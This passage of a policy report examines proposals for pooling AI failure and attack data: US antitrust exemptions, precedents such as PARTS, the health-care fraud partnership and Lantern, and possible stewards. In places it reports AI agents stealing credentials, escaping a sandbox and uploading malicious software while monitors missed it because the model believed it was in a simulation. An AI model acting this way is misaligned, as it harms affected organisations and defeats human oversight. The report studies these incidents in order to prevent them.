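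The Act lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025. Congress then renewed it for short periods, the second of which ran to 30 September 2026. Protection after that date depends on a further renewal, so companies should confirm that one is in force before relying on the Act. ArcaMax reports that a draft AI bill would extend the Act through fiscal 2035, and that political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency have helped delay a long-term renewal.

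Even in force, the Act would cover only part of what AI companies want to share. The theft of credentials from Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is close to what Congress had in mind, but copying another company's model through distillation fits less well. A distillation campaign may involve only thousands of accounts asking questions in breach of a provider's terms, and the Act excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Sen. Schiff's office argues that AI threat-sharing has no protection equivalent to that for sharing cyber threats.

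### The bill of July 2026

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July to fill this gap. Members of both parties introduced it in the House on the same day. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information and assistance about six risks from AI:

- theft, copying or military use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security;
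- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to monitor, contain or shut down an AI system;
- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in ways that create a substantial risk of any of these;
- vulnerability to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

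The fourth item would probably cover an agent that escaped its sandbox, but it would not cover an agent that ordered 400 chairs instead of 40, a biased recruitment tool, or most cases of deleted files. Most of what a telemetry pool would count is therefore outside the bill, and members would have to rely on ordinary antitrust law when sharing that data.

To qualify for the protection, companies must also act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, and no more than an insubstantial part of the activity may serve any other purpose. A company that receives information must have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses of it. The bill does not permit exchanges of price or cost information. If somebody sues, the company must prove that it more likely than not met the good-faith and purpose requirements.

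Putting the burden of proof on the company makes the exemption harder to abuse, but it also reduces the certainty that supporters want. A company might have to go through much of an expensive lawsuit before a judge decided whether the exemption applied. It would also have to be careful how it used the pool's results, because a salesperson who used a confidential benchmark to win a customer would give a plaintiff evidence that the exchange had another purpose.

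The Justice Department could seek a court order against an exchange that violated antitrust law. A company that proved its good faith could still lose if the department showed that the exchange was likely to increase AI security risks overall. An earlier text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have given the government more discretion by denying the exemption if the attorney general or the FTC determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or being unreasonably anticompetitive. The July bill leaves out the FTC and requires the Justice Department to make its case in court.

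### Sharing data and slowing down

The bill contains a second exemption, which has little to do with data. It would let companies agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI in order to reduce the same six risks, as long as they notified the Justice Department first. Most of the political argument has been about this kind of agreement.

Antitrust law treats sharing safety data very differently from agreeing to delay model releases. Sharing data leaves each company free to decide what to build and sell, but an agreement to delay releases restricts what customers can buy. Just Security, which supports the bill, acknowledges that coordinated limits on releases could be illegal per se. Safety is a weak defence for such limits. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that low bids would lead to dangerous structures.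 Members of a data pool would not need a safety defence, because they could claim that the pool helps each of them make a better product.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on 12 September for the industry to slow down together. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued all four companies, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The subscribers allege that the leaders' statements were part of an illegal agreement that would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, but OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for one.

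The reaction in Washington was mostly hostile. In Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Senator Josh Hawley says "there is no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both more regulation and permission to agree on limits. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. That report describes a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, so the criticism does not apply directly to a pool of failure records.

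Supporters have also tried to use the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Representative Bob Latta tried this in June with the House amendment. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. By 15 October the full House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The separate July bill went to the judiciary committees. Neither route appears to have produced an exemption by early December.

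Putting both exemptions in one bill was probably a mistake, because a legislator who fears a cartel has good reason to oppose the second but much less reason to oppose the first. Organisers of a pool would do better to seek protection only for data sharing.

States might offer another route. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that state governments can authorise safety coordination without breaching federal antitrust law. The Supreme Court has long allowed states to replace competition with regulation, but a state must clearly adopt the policy and actively supervise the companies involved. Supervisors would probably need to see how the pool worked and perhaps some of its records, and companies may object to that access more than to the legal uncertainty.

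### Whether the law is the real obstacle

Supporters of the bill have evidence that uncertainty prevents some cooperation. The Frontier Model Forum's members, for example, have avoided discussing how to counter distillation. In a 2024 analysis quoted by Just Security, the Institute for Law & AI predicted that risk-averse company lawyers would not let ordinary researchers talk freely to their counterparts elsewhere. Small companies with few lawyers may be even more cautious. Lawfare points out that companies may avoid cooperating merely because they think enforcers might object.

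Others think the companies have more freedom than they admit. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in agency guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. However, the Chamber had asked about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, and the experts might have been less concerned about data sharing. Hanley and Rao call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

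Some supporters also have an interest in the outcome. The Just Security article was written by people who work with the Law Reform Institute, which developed an earlier version of the proposal and advised the bill's sponsors. The article also acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, similarly argues in a statement published by Rep. Whitesides's office that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent" if they could coordinate without legal risk.

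Antitrust law, which the companies cite, is unlikely to be the main reason that no telemetry pool exists. The companies already exchange warnings through the Forum, so the law evidently leaves some room for sharing. Yet no group of developers appears to share old, aggregated failure rates through a steward, although this is among the legally safest exchanges that rivals could design. Antitrust law more convincingly explains the lack of joint action against distillation.

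### Three exchanges compared

The factors that courts and regulators consider give quite different results for three things a pool might share.

| Factor | Failure rates, six months old | Live attack indicators | Weekly use by customer segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Product safety | Stolen credentials, network addresses, hashed prompts | Sales |
| Age | Six months | Minutes or hours | One week |
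| Detail | One rate for each type of failure | Individual attacks and accounts | Each developer's sessions in banking, health care and so on |
| Aggregation | Median of all members | None | None |
| Who sees it | Members, with a public summary | Security teams | All members |
| Effect of a concentrated market | Members may identify a dominant company's rate | A joint ban could shut a customer out of the market | Members can easily track each other's sales |
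| Likely result | Lawful | Sharing lawful; joint bans risky | Probably unlawful |

Sharing failure rates after a delay poses little danger to competition as long as the steward keeps each developer's session count confidential. The steward can therefore publish a developer's failure rate or its number of failures, but not both, because together they reveal the session count. For example, a developer with 12 failures at a rate of two per 10,000 sessions must have had 60,000 sessions.

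Pool members would break the law if they used a benchmark to agree on what level of safety was sufficient. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler, in technical meetings, not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond what the law required. Each member of a pool should therefore set its own safety targets and never discuss them with the others.

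Attack indicators have to be recent and specific to be useful, but they reveal little about prices or sales. The competition risk comes from how companies act on them. If each provider receives a warning, checks its own logs and decides for itself whether to close an account, the exchange resembles the one that the agencies approved in 2014. But providers that agree to ban a customer together may be organising a boycott, which could harm a small competitor or an academic researcher mistaken for a distillation campaign. The July bill's information-sharing exemption does not protect boycotts. Joint limits on the use of AI might qualify under the bill's second exemption, with prior notice to the Justice Department.

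Usage figures by customer segment would help a company detect a rival's secret discounts more than any other figures. Safety analysts also have a legitimate use for them, because a failure rate for all customers can hide a serious problem in hospitals. The steward could meet that need by collecting session counts under strict confidentiality, calculating a failure rate for each broad segment and releasing only the rates. If a segment has fewer than five contributors, or if one contributor accounts for most of its sessions, the steward should release nothing for that segment and raise any problem privately with the companies concerned.

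## What happened when carmakers, health insurers and online platforms pooled data

Competing carmakers pool their records with a steward, which releases only combined results. They modelled the pool on ASIAS, as US health insurers and government agencies had done with theirs a few years earlier. Technology companies instead exchange warnings about people who sexually exploit children. All three groups have published results, which offer some evidence of whether the airlines' arrangement works outside aviation.

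### How PARTS links cars to crashes

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) began in 2018. Its members are carmakers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, and MITRE is its steward. In *Partnership to Improve Safety on America’s Roads Expands*, PARTS announced that Subaru and Mazda had joined the original six carmakers. According to NHTSA's *PARTS*, 13 carmakers have now contributed data, including Tesla and Volkswagen, and participants account for about 90% of new US vehicle sales. The US transport department fully funds the partnership.

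PARTS mainly studies driver-assistance features such as automatic emergency braking, which brakes the car when it detects a likely collision ahead. A carmaker knows which cars it built with the feature but not which of them later crashed. The police record the crashes, but they usually don't know what features the factory installed. Both record the vehicle identification number (VIN), a 17-character code unique to each car, so MITRE can join the two sets of records.

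PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) combined nine carmakers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states on 21.2 million crashes between 2016 and 2023. MITRE matched the records by VIN and found 7.7 million crashed vehicles with known equipment, of which 2.1 million had been in the kinds of crash relevant to the study.

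To compare crash rates, analysts would normally need to know how far each car had driven. PARTS avoids this with a method called quasi-induced exposure, which uses the number of times that other cars hit a group of cars from behind as a stand-in for how much the group drives. Emergency braking should stop a car from hitting the one in front, but it should make little difference to whether the car behind hits it. If S is the number of cars that struck another from behind and C is the number that another car struck, then

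reduction in crashes = 1 − (S with braking ÷ C with braking) ÷ (S without braking ÷ C without braking)

In an invented example, cars without the feature struck other cars 1,000 times and were struck 1,000 times, while cars with it struck others 300 times and were struck 600 times. The ratio of striking to being struck is 1 without the feature and 0.5 with it, so the feature halved the rate of these crashes. Using ratios accounts for the fact that fewer cars on the road have the feature. The real studies also adjust for things like the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

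By this method, cars with emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes. The reduction rose from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) used the same data to estimate the effect on injuries. The table gives the estimated reductions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature and type of crash | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Fatal or serious injury |
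|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking; front-to-rear | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 55.3% (53.8 to 56.8) | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) |
| Pedestrian emergency braking; car hits a pedestrian or cyclist | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2), injury crashes only | 7.9% (2.1 to 13.3) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |
| Lane-departure warning alone; single car leaves the road | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7) | 5% (−0.7 to 9.4) | No significant reduction |
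| Warning plus lane keeping and lane centring; single car leaves the road | 4% (1.3 to 7.4) | 11% (4.9 to 15.9) | 12% (0.9 to 21.2) |

The estimate in the first row is very precise for safety research, but the intervals widen quickly as the crashes become rarer. Even with 98 million vehicles, PARTS could not produce a stable estimate for fatal crashes alone. An AI data pool would have the same difficulty measuring the rarest and worst failures.

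The studies have other limits. The PARTS data show whether a car left the factory with a feature but not whether the driver had switched it off. This may partly explain the weak results for lane keeping, which drivers use less than the other features. Newer cars also tend to crash less for reasons unrelated to these features, so the analysts subtract an adjustment for model years from 2020 onwards. Police officers, not doctors, judge how bad the injuries are.

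The latest study, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), was published in August and identifies conditions in which cars with a feature make up an unusually large share of the crashes it is supposed to prevent. For emergency braking, these were crashes involving older drivers, curved roads and wintry surfaces. For pedestrian emergency braking, they were crashes with people aged 15 to 19. These associations do not establish that the brakes perform badly on ice, for example, but they can help engineers decide what to investigate.

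### The carmakers' version of telemetry

Most of this work uses factory records, which are much less revealing than conversation logs. *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) describes a trial that is the closest PARTS has come to pooling telemetry. Nine carmakers supplied mileage readings for 8.6 million vehicles, but only for two models each, a small SUV and a pickup truck. Three carmakers sent readings transmitted by the cars, four sent readings taken by dealers during servicing, and two sent both.

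The carmakers' files used different field names, date formats and reporting intervals, and some readings were in kilometres. MITRE replaced the VINs with consistent codes, discarded impossible readings and estimated each car's mileage at the end of every year. The resulting dataset had 279,993 crashed vehicles of known mileage and equipment. According to NHTSA, the estimated share of front-to-rear crashes prevented by emergency braking was 50% using the mileage data and 48% using the older method.

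The trial also tested the assumption behind the older method. Per mile driven, cars with emergency braking were rear-ended either less often or about as often as cars without it. If they are rear-ended less often, the older method slightly understates the benefit of emergency braking, which is a safer error than overstating it.

The most useful finding for an AI pool may be that the analysts needed little detail, and nobody had to share records of individual trips. Mileage estimates remained reliable when readings were several months apart, and annual or monthly totals were enough for some analyses.

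### What carmakers learn about one another

MITRE gives each carmaker combined, anonymous results to compare with its own vehicles. PARTS publishes the names of the contributors but not their individual results. A vehicle category, such as minivans, must include models from at least three carmakers. That minimum is lower than the five contributors required by the old American antitrust safety zone for price and cost data, but sharing crash rates is less dangerous to competition than sharing prices. In the injury study, analysts also merged some model years to keep the results anonymous.

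Because of this anonymity, car buyers cannot find out from PARTS which carmaker's brakes work worst. PARTS also requires all its members to agree on decisions, and NHTSA has one vote like every other member. That rule probably made joining easier, but it also lets any carmaker block a study it would find embarrassing.

A large carmaker doesn't necessarily need the pool. CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) reports that General Motors and the University of Michigan studied more than 700,000 police-reported crashes of GM vehicles and found 57% fewer injury crashes with emergency braking. The pooled figure was similar, at 55%, although the two studies may define injuries differently. The study was the eighth in GM's own series. But GM could not produce an industry norm alone, and a small carmaker could not have matched GM's sample.

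PARTS has clearly produced knowledge, but it is unclear whether it has made anyone safer. The 49% figure measures the effect of the brakes rather than the effect of the partnership. The improvement in newer cars is also weak evidence that the partnership made them safer, because carmakers had already designed most of the 2021–2023 models by the time PARTS completed its first study of effectiveness in 2022. PARTS does not appear to have published an example of a carmaker changing a design because of its findings.

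### One doctor, three insurers

The Healthcare Fraud Prevention Partnership, which the federal agency CMS oversees, started in 2012 with 21 members. By the end of 2024 it had 310, including 144 private insurers, 50 state agencies that run Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) and 81 law-enforcement bodies, according to CMS's *Healthcare Fraud Prevention Partnership Biennial Report to Congress* (2026). MITRE was the first steward, but the contractor CSRA had taken over by November 2016, when the partnership's *Generalized Claims Data Call Submission* (2016) introduced a process meant to make submitting data easier.

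Members contribute claims, the bills that doctors, hospitals and pharmacies send to insurers. The steward matches each provider's claims across insurers using the identification number that American health-care providers put on their bills. Suppose a therapist bills three insurers for nine hours each on the same day. Each insurer sees a long but plausible day, and only the steward can see that the hours total 27. The partnership planned to repeat a study of such "improbable days" in 2025 or 2026. Other studies have looked for excessive billing of online consultations and for diabetes drugs prescribed to people with no record of diabetes.

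CMS's *Benefits of HFPP Membership* states that no member can see another's data directly, as in ASIAS. But the steward names the providers it suspects of fraud, because insurers need the names to investigate. The anonymity protects the companies that contribute data but not the people in the records, which is nearly the opposite of what an AI pool would promise its users.

Only 94 of the 310 members were sharing claims by the end of 2024. Some of the others, such as police forces, have no claims to share. But even if all 94 were private insurers or state Medicaid agencies, they would make up less than half of those two groups. The partnership reserves some of its most specific reports for members that share data, but this has evidently not persuaded everyone to share.

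The pool held 89.6 billion claims records by then. Its steward completed 22 studies in 2023 and 2024 and sent out 1,239 reports tailored to individual members. A separate machine-learning project searched 4.3 billion records and flagged 35.7 million as potentially high-risk, far more than investigators could follow up. The partnership ended the project in 2024 because of its cost, the resources it needed and a lack of interest from members.

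Evidence that the partnership saves money comes almost entirely from its members. They reported $62.2 million in savings for 2023 and 2024, but had recovered only $8.2 million and expected to recover or collect the rest later. Only federal agencies must report their savings. In its report, CMS does not compare the savings with the cost of running the partnership.

CMS also overstates the growth in results. It reports that members opened 340 cases, an increase of 198%. That percentage matches a comparison with only the 114 cases that non-federal members opened in 2021 and 2022. Federal members had opened another 22, so the real increase was 150%. In about 2018, MITRE credited its analyses with saving members hundreds of millions of dollars but gave no breakdown. The savings in CMS's figures for 2021 to 2024 total about $100 million.

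The main independent review is *CMS Fraud Prevention System* (2017), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The members GAO interviewed said the partnership had helped them, but GAO did not consider them representative. HealthPayerIntelligence lists some of the partnership's products, including a database of providers that were not really operating and a collection of misused billing codes. This is decent evidence that members learned useful things from each other, but nobody appears to have independently estimated how much fraud the partnership prevents.

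### Lantern

The Tech Coalition, an industry association, runs Lantern for companies that want to warn each other about child sexual exploitation. Lantern began in 2023 after a two-year pilot. If someone approaches a child in a game, moves the conversation to a messaging service and demands payment through a third company's app, each company sees only what happens on its own service.

When a member finds such abuse, it can upload a "signal": a web address, an image hash, account details, or a keyword or prompt for generating abusive images. Other members check the signal against their own services. Lantern had 31 member companies at the end of 2025, including three financial institutions, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*. Only 15 companies contributed to the 983,602 signals shared that year, nearly all of which were web addresses and hashes.

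The results are hard to interpret.

| Action by members that received signals | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts acted against | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses blocked or removed | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content acted against | 7,048 | 17,778 |

The 2024 figures are from the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. Action against accounts fell by 69% while the number of companies that met Lantern's standard for active participation rose from 12 to 23. The signals may have become less useful, since the coalition says members shared less account information and some signals arrived after the recipient had dealt with the problem. Companies may also have changed how they count. Reporting is voluntary, so the coalition calls its totals a minimum and warns against reading much into year-to-year changes.

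Individual cases are more persuasive. Twitch, a video-streaming service, shared signals that led Meta to a Facebook account whose owner appeared to be exploiting several boys. He seemed to be the head coach of a children's football academy in Britain. Meta reported its findings, and the police later confirmed his arrest. Twitch had already made its own report to the US clearing house for such cases, so the police might have reached him anyway. In another case, Brazilian police rescued an infant, but they seem to have acted on Meta's report to the authorities. The Lantern signals helped other companies ban related accounts.

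Sharing signals can also harm innocent people. In 2021 Google closed the account of a father who had photographed his son's swollen groin for a doctor, and refused to restore it even after the police cleared him. Lantern was not involved, but an exchange could spread such a mistake to 30 companies. Lantern tries to prevent this by requiring each recipient to investigate for itself, and it does not automate bans.

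The Tech Coalition commissioned a human-rights assessment from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy, before the launch. BSR says members have committed to refuse contributions from governments and to disclose any government request for access within 14 days. The assessment also considered risks to privacy, free expression and equal treatment.

Accountability is weaker, because the coalition chose and paid its assessor and only companies can belong. Meta, one of Lantern's most prominent members, also supplied its technology and helps to manage it (Meta, 2023). Lantern's main measures count the accounts, content and web addresses acted against, but not the people whom companies banned by mistake, so outsiders cannot judge whether the safeguards work.

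### Which conditions AI shares

| Condition | PARTS | Health-care fraud partnership | Lantern | AI telemetry pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | None | Explicit authority in federal law since December 2020; joining is voluntary | None; members sign a contract | None |
| Common identifier | VIN | Provider's number | Web addresses, hashes, account details | Hashes and credentials for attacks; little for ordinary failures |
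| Agreed outcome | Crash in a police report | Money recovered or expected; cases opened | Action under each company's own rules | No common list of harmful actions |
| Members | 13 carmakers have contributed | 310, of which 94 share claims | 31, of which 15 shared signals in 2025 | A few large developers and many deployers |
| Time to first result | Four years to the first study of effectiveness | About a year | Within the two-year pilot | – |
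| Public reporting | Full studies with methods and error margins | Report to Congress every two years | Annual report with voluntary counts | – |

The table suggests that a legal mandate matters less than might be expected, since PARTS and Lantern both operate without one. The first two cases depend more on an identifier that companies already used for other reasons, such as the VIN in PARTS. Lantern's members can also compare web addresses and hashes directly.

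AI developers have similar identifiers for attacks, so they could follow Lantern fairly closely in matching stolen credentials or distillation campaigns. They would also have a motive to share, because reporting a criminal or a fraudster doesn't expose a company's own mistakes. PARTS is the better precedent for counting failures, since its carmakers expose the performance of their own products. But PARTS relies on police reports, which carmakers neither write nor control, and AI has no general equivalent.

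Some uses of AI do leave an outside record. When the purchasing assistant ordered 400 chairs instead of 40, the supplier recorded an order number and later a return. A pool for purchasing agents could match the software company's logs with suppliers' records of returns, much as MITRE matches factory records with crash records. It would need the suppliers' agreement, and many returns would have nothing to do with AI, but it would not depend on the software company noticing its own failures.

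AI companies could also use the carmakers' method of working without mileage. If one version of the assistant asks users to confirm large orders and another does not, a company could compare wrong orders in each version with another event that becomes more common with use but should not depend on the confirmation step, such as the supplier's system failing to respond. The two ratios would give an estimate of how many wrong orders the step prevents, which the company could share without revealing its session counts. It would first have to check the assumption against its real totals, as PARTS did. If the confirmation step made users abandon orders, the supplier's system would receive fewer requests and fail to respond less often, and the estimate would be too low.

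None of the three partnerships has good evidence of how much harm it prevents overall, partly because none set out to compare companies that received its findings with companies that did not. An AI pool could plan this comparison from the start. For minor faults, the steward could send each finding to a random half of the members a month before the rest and count how often the fault occurred in each group. With six members, the results for one finding would prove very little, but the combined results for 30 or 40 might show whether sharing findings reduces faults.

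## Who could run the pool and act on its findings

In an experiment like that, the steward would wait a month before telling half the members about a fault it knew of. Companies would accept this only from a body they trusted, and no existing organisation is an obvious choice. Most of the bodies that could force a company to fix a fault are the ones that companies least want reading their records.

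### What a steward needs

A good steward would have:

- independence from its contributors, so that it can tell the largest of them that its failure rate is the worst, and from the authorities that might fine them;
- the skill to write queries, test detectors and interpret agent traces;
- security that can withstand hackers working for governments;
- funding that lasts, since ASIAS needed eight years to win agreement on merging records flight by flight;
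- legal authority to receive records and resist demands for them;
- acceptance outside its home country;
- enough power or influence to make companies act on its findings.

These requirements conflict, most obviously over money. Suppose a steward costs $6 million a year and six members pay according to their use. If company A has 90% of all sessions, it pays $5.4 million, and the steward can't risk offending it. If each member pays $1 million instead, a company with 2% of the sessions pays more than eight times what it would have paid by use, and it may leave. Government funding avoids both problems but makes the steward depend on annual budgets and on whoever is in office.

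If the steward can punish companies, they will carefully edit the records they share. An independent steward would also be hard to staff, because many of the people best able to interpret an agent trace work for a developer or used to. Legal authority comes from national governments, so a steward that the US Congress had set up and protected might not reassure a company in France.

### Nine candidates

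The table describes each candidate as of early December 2026, or at the latest date given.

| Candidate | Status | Independent of AI companies | Independent of enforcers | Relevant experience | Power to make companies act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | Operating | Yes | Mostly; federal agencies fund it | Pooled confidential records in several industries | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Operating | Yes | Partly; a government body without enforcement powers | Model testing | None |
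| UK AI Security Institute | Operating | Yes | Partly; a government body without enforcement powers | Testing several labs' models | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | Operating | No | Yes | Exchanging warnings | Peer pressure |
| US AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) | Proposed; no timeline in February 2026 | Undecided | Doubtful; Homeland Security would lead it | None yet | Undecided |
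| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | No | Yes | None yet | Undecided |
| EU AI Office | Operating | Yes | No; it helps enforce the AI Act | Supervising developers | Strong, within the EU |
| OECD | Operating | Yes | Yes | Collecting public reports of incidents | None |
| University or new non-profit | Not set up | Depends on its funding | Yes | Depends on its staff | Only what members agree to |

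MITRE has by far the most relevant experience, but its dependence on federal contracts is a weakness. In April 2025 it warned that government funding for its work on CVE, the public list of software vulnerabilities, would run out the next day. The government extended the contract at the last moment. An AI pool would need several years of funding in advance, and even then some foreign companies would hesitate to send records to an American government contractor.

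CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, knows more about frontier models. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* describes CAISI's evaluations, which since June have included a classified benchmarking process. Classified work may help CAISI verify a dangerous finding, but it is a poor basis for benchmarks that companies in other countries are supposed to trust. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* calls for a stronger CAISI. But because CAISI is a government agency, the Stored Communications Act would make it harder for CAISI than for a private steward to receive records of customers' sessions.

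The UK institute has already traced a stolen token from one lab's agent to another's because it was testing both models. Like CAISI, it would be better at reproducing failures than at holding records of ordinary use. Developers already let these institutes test their models, but giving them what customers typed into those models would be very different.

The proposed US sharing centre has made little progress. The Trump administration announced the AI-ISAC in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 as a way for companies to share emerging threats with each other and with the government. According to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), an official at the federal cybersecurity agency said in February 2026 that there was no timeline for creating it. Even if the centre opens, it would mainly share information about threats, so it would resemble the Forum's exchange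 more than ASIAS.

The EU AI Office could order a developer to fix a problem, but it also helps decide whether the developer has broken the law. A company that could be fined 3% of its sales would be foolish to report its unexplained near misses to the same office.

The OECD can influence governments but cannot order a company to do anything. It runs a public monitor of AI incidents and has published work towards a common reporting framework, so it could help settle definitions. As an international organisation, it has legal immunities that generally protect its archives from national courts, which would be valuable to a pool. However, it has no experience of analysing companies' confidential logs and would have to build that capacity.

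A new non-profit could have the right rules from the start, including a board with only a minority of contributors, but it would have no staff, secure systems or reputation. A university could supply some of the staff, but public universities in the United States are often subject to public-records laws, and research grants usually end after a few years. MITRE looks like the better choice for a pilot project in the United States, although a new non-profit would be a serious alternative if a funder guaranteed five years of operation.

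### What the Frontier Model Forum exchanges

The Frontier Model Forum is the only candidate with an agreement that leading developers have already signed. In March 2025, its six members agreed to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum deliberately kept the scope narrow so that people working on a particular risk would receive only information they could use.

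The agreement lists nine permitted uses. Members may use what they receive to:

- detect threats;
- train models to be safer, including by generating artificial examples that address known gaps;
- plan their response to incidents;
- evaluate models;
- strengthen safeguards;
- do safety research;
- write internal safety policies;
- monitor for misuse and unusual behaviour;
- find weaknesses in their own systems.

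These limits matter because a warning about a dangerous capability could also help a rival build it, but they are hard to enforce. A rival that trains a model on examples derived from the warning may also improve the model in other ways, and the company that issued the warning would have little chance of proving it.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, outlines the first year's results. Members shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. It planned to try sharing with other frontier developers next and, where necessary, to build channels to governments. In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and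 Google announced that they would use the Forum to share information about Chinese distillation campaigns.

This is real cooperation, but the Forum has published no count of warnings sent, weaknesses fixed or days saved. The agreement does not pool session counts, routine logs or failure rates. An assistant's mistaken order of 400 chairs fits none of the three categories unless somebody has already traced the mistake to a weakness in a model. The Forum could extend its exchange to cover such cases, but because its only members are developers, it would be badly placed to judge which of them was doing worst.

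### A self-regulator without a regulator

Three of the Forum's members, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are planning a second organisation, an AI standards body. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that the three were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would proceed without government oversight. They do not appear to have launched the body by early December.

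*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes plans for a body, tentatively named SAFA, that would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. SAFA would be modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. But FINRA's power comes largely from the government. Most brokers that deal with the public must belong to it by law, it can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. SAFA would have no government supervisor, and its founders have not set out how it would enforce its standards.

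Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted government involvement. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李, gives the fullest account and attributes the change to a White House plan for a public-private regulator that stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Their working group has not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. Some of its members think CAISI lacks the resources for the growing amount of testing, but nobody has decided how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work.

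Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside SAFA's first round of assessments. 李 also reports that some people in the industry fear SAFA's standards could keep competitors out. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, since companies and politicians sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation.

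SAFA could still be useful to a pool. A common rule for reporting incidents would settle some of the definitions that companies now choose for themselves, and certified auditors could check whether members had searched their logs properly. But SAFA should not be the steward, because smaller developers would have to entrust records of their sales and failures to a body founded by their three strongest rivals, and competition authorities would scrutinize the arrangement closely.

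### What SAFE members would report

The Shared AI Findings Exchange has a broader group of backers and a more detailed plan. It was drafted by companies in the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched in July 2026. The alliance published the draft for comment on 4 August.

According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report when an AI system enters or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also have to report certain near misses. A company could not excuse itself by saying that its model thought it was in a simulation. That rule would have covered the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software. Anthropic's new monitors later missed that incident because the model thought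 it was in a simulation.

Members would preserve the prompts, agent traces, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials involved. This is close to the evidence an investigator would need, but storing working credentials is dangerous. Members should revoke them before storing them, or store only hashes.

The draft sets these deadlines, as Axios and Cybersecurity Dive describe them:

| Action | Deadline |
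|---|---|
| Warn affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data | 72 hours |
| Send a confidential first report to SAFE | Four business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report | 30 days, if appropriate |
| Report on repairs | 90 days |

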